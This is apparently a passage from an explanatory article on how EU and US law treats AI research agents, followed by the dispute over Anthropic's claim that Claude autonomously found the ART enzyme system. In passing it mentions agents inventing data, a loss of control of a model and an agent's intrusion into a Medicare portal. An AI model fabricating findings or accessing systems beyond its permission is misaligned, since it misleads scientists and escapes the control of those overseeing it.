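The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, along with their output. The article does not exclude products that researchers pay for, so Edison could argue that it covers Kosmos. Anthropic would find this harder to argue for Claude Science, which runs on general models that people also use to write emails. Recital 25, part of the Act's introductory explanation, says that other AI systems remain under the Act even if people use them for research, so a scientist who analyses her data with an ordinary chatbot does not make the chatbot exempt.

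The exemption probably matters less than it seems. The Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as programs that screen job applicants, and its list of high-risk uses in Annex III does not include scientific research. General-purpose models have had their own rules since 2 August 2025. Under Article 55, developers of the most capable ones must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Article 3 defines serious incidents by outcomes such as death, serious damage to health or serious harm to property or the environment, and a false claim about mouse neurons is not an outcome of that kind.

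Two American state laws also require developers to report incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026 and applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. This almost certainly includes Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, but probably not Edison. Covered developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

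The law defines such incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The California deadline would probably not have applied to the intrusion into the Medicare portal. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish how they use outside evaluators to assess catastrophic risks, but they need not commission an audit under the Act. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Neither state requires anyone to check whether an agent's scientific findings are correct.

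The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, comes closer to covering ordinary errors. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for damage from defects, even if the victim can't prove negligence. Member states must apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But it covers only injuries, damage to private property and the loss of data not used professionally, so the biologist could not claim for six wasted months or a corrupted research dataset.

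The law is stricter with scientists. The US Public Health Service's rule on research misconduct, 42 CFR Part 93, covers research with federal health funding, and its current version has applied since 1 January 2026. A scientist who reports fabricated data commits misconduct if she does so intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and recklessness means indifference to a known risk of fabrication. Honest error is exempt, but a user who has accepted terms warning that outputs may be false, and then publishes an agent's invented data without opening the notebook, might have trouble claiming it. The warnings could therefore expose her to a misconduct finding as well as a financial loss.

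### A dispute over an enzyme system

In September 2026, a scientist accused Anthropic of taking credit for a finding his group already had. He had used the model underlying Anthropic's agent for years, and Anthropic had opened its own biology laboratory that year. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), published on 23 September, describes the discovery as autonomous, with "only high-level direction from our scientists".

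The system occurs in viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of a gene for a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a gene for a protein of unknown function, and a series of short DNA repeats beside them. The repeats resemble CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. Nobody has yet shown what it does, and the preprint has not been peer reviewed.

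According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours and found more than 200,000 genes for this type of enzyme. They narrowed these down to 20, and one agent noticed the repeats. Anthropic acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself and claimed only that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the wider system, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*.

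Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he first came across the enzymes in 2022 and is a co-inventor on a company's 2023 patent filing that includes them. He had used Claude for about three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared with it drafts of his dissertation and of an unpublished paper on the system. Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* gives his view of what may have happened.

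| Question | Anthropic's account | Mestre's account | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who first recognised the repeats and the second protein? | Apparently Claude; the company knew of no published description | His group, more than a year earlier | The Indian Express; The Irish Times |
| How much did people direct the search? | They gave the initial instructions, and agents chose the leads | Probably more than "autonomous discovery" suggests | Hindustan Times; Scripps News |
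| Did his work reach the model? | No. Claude did not train on user transcripts, and the biology team can't see them | Possibly, but he can't show it and does not allege deliberate taking | The Irish Times; Scripps News |

Mestre's claim to have been first looks strong. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said that he and others had discussed these systems with Mestre for years, and New York Times reporters reviewed messages and figures that documented the research. Anthropic's reply does not contradict this, because it refers only to published work.

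There is much less evidence that Mestre's data reached the model. He pointed out that the systems are rare and that their repeats are hard to tell from random sequence, so he doubted that agents could find them so quickly. Both groups had also analysed the same 2022 experiment, which recorded the RNA in a microbe infected by these viruses. But anyone who had found the repeats would have good reason to look at that experiment, and Mestre allowed for coincidence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system, which suggests that several groups were already close. Patent applications normally become public after 18 months, so the model could also have learned about the enzymes, though perhaps not the repeats, from a public source. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* concluded in October that there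 was no established evidence that Anthropic had used his unpublished work.

Outsiders cannot easily verify Anthropic's denial. It is also broader than the company's general policy, which lets Anthropic train on individual users' conversations if their privacy settings allow it. Anthropic's announcement describes a single team that does everything from training Claude in biology to running the experiments, so keeping customers' conversations separate from the company's own research depends on internal controls.

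Mestre thinks undisclosed human guidance is the more plausible explanation. The agents were given five example enzymes to start from, and Anthropic's scientists did not describe their precise prompts, so other researchers can't tell how much the examples narrowed the search. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London was more impressed, and saw it as a real shift that the agents had to judge for themselves what was interesting in the data.

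Anthropic could settle part of this by publishing the prompts and the agents' trajectories. It could also repeat the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre shared his work on the repeats. If that model also found the repeats, his conversations would not be necessary to explain the discovery. If it failed, the result would be ambiguous, since older models are also weaker.

Anthropic's terms require customers who buy Claude through Amazon to check its factual claims themselves, while the announcement's headline credits Claude with the discovery. If ART turns out to be a misreading of the data, the six human authors will have to correct the preprint.

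Owning an agent's output would not have helped Mestre either. Ai2, for example, assigns its users whatever rights it has in their outputs. If our biologist and a rival gave the same agent the same public dataset, both might receive the flippase claim. Each would own her copy, but scientists would usually give credit to whoever published first.

Confidentiality therefore matters more to the biologist than ownership, and Edison's default settings may not protect her discovery. According to the company's FAQ, uploaded data files stay private and Edison does not train on them without explicit permission, but it may train on inputs and outputs unless the user opts out. By default, her table would be protected, but Edison could train on her research question and the finished report, which contains the discovery.

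Finkelstein expects many scientists to hesitate before sharing unpublished results with these tools. Mestre started using Claude Science only in August and is now moving his projects to other companies' models. Switching may not protect him, since a new provider could also start its own biology research. He could have protected his claim to be first by posting a dated preprint before he uploaded the material, but that would have shown his findings to rivals.
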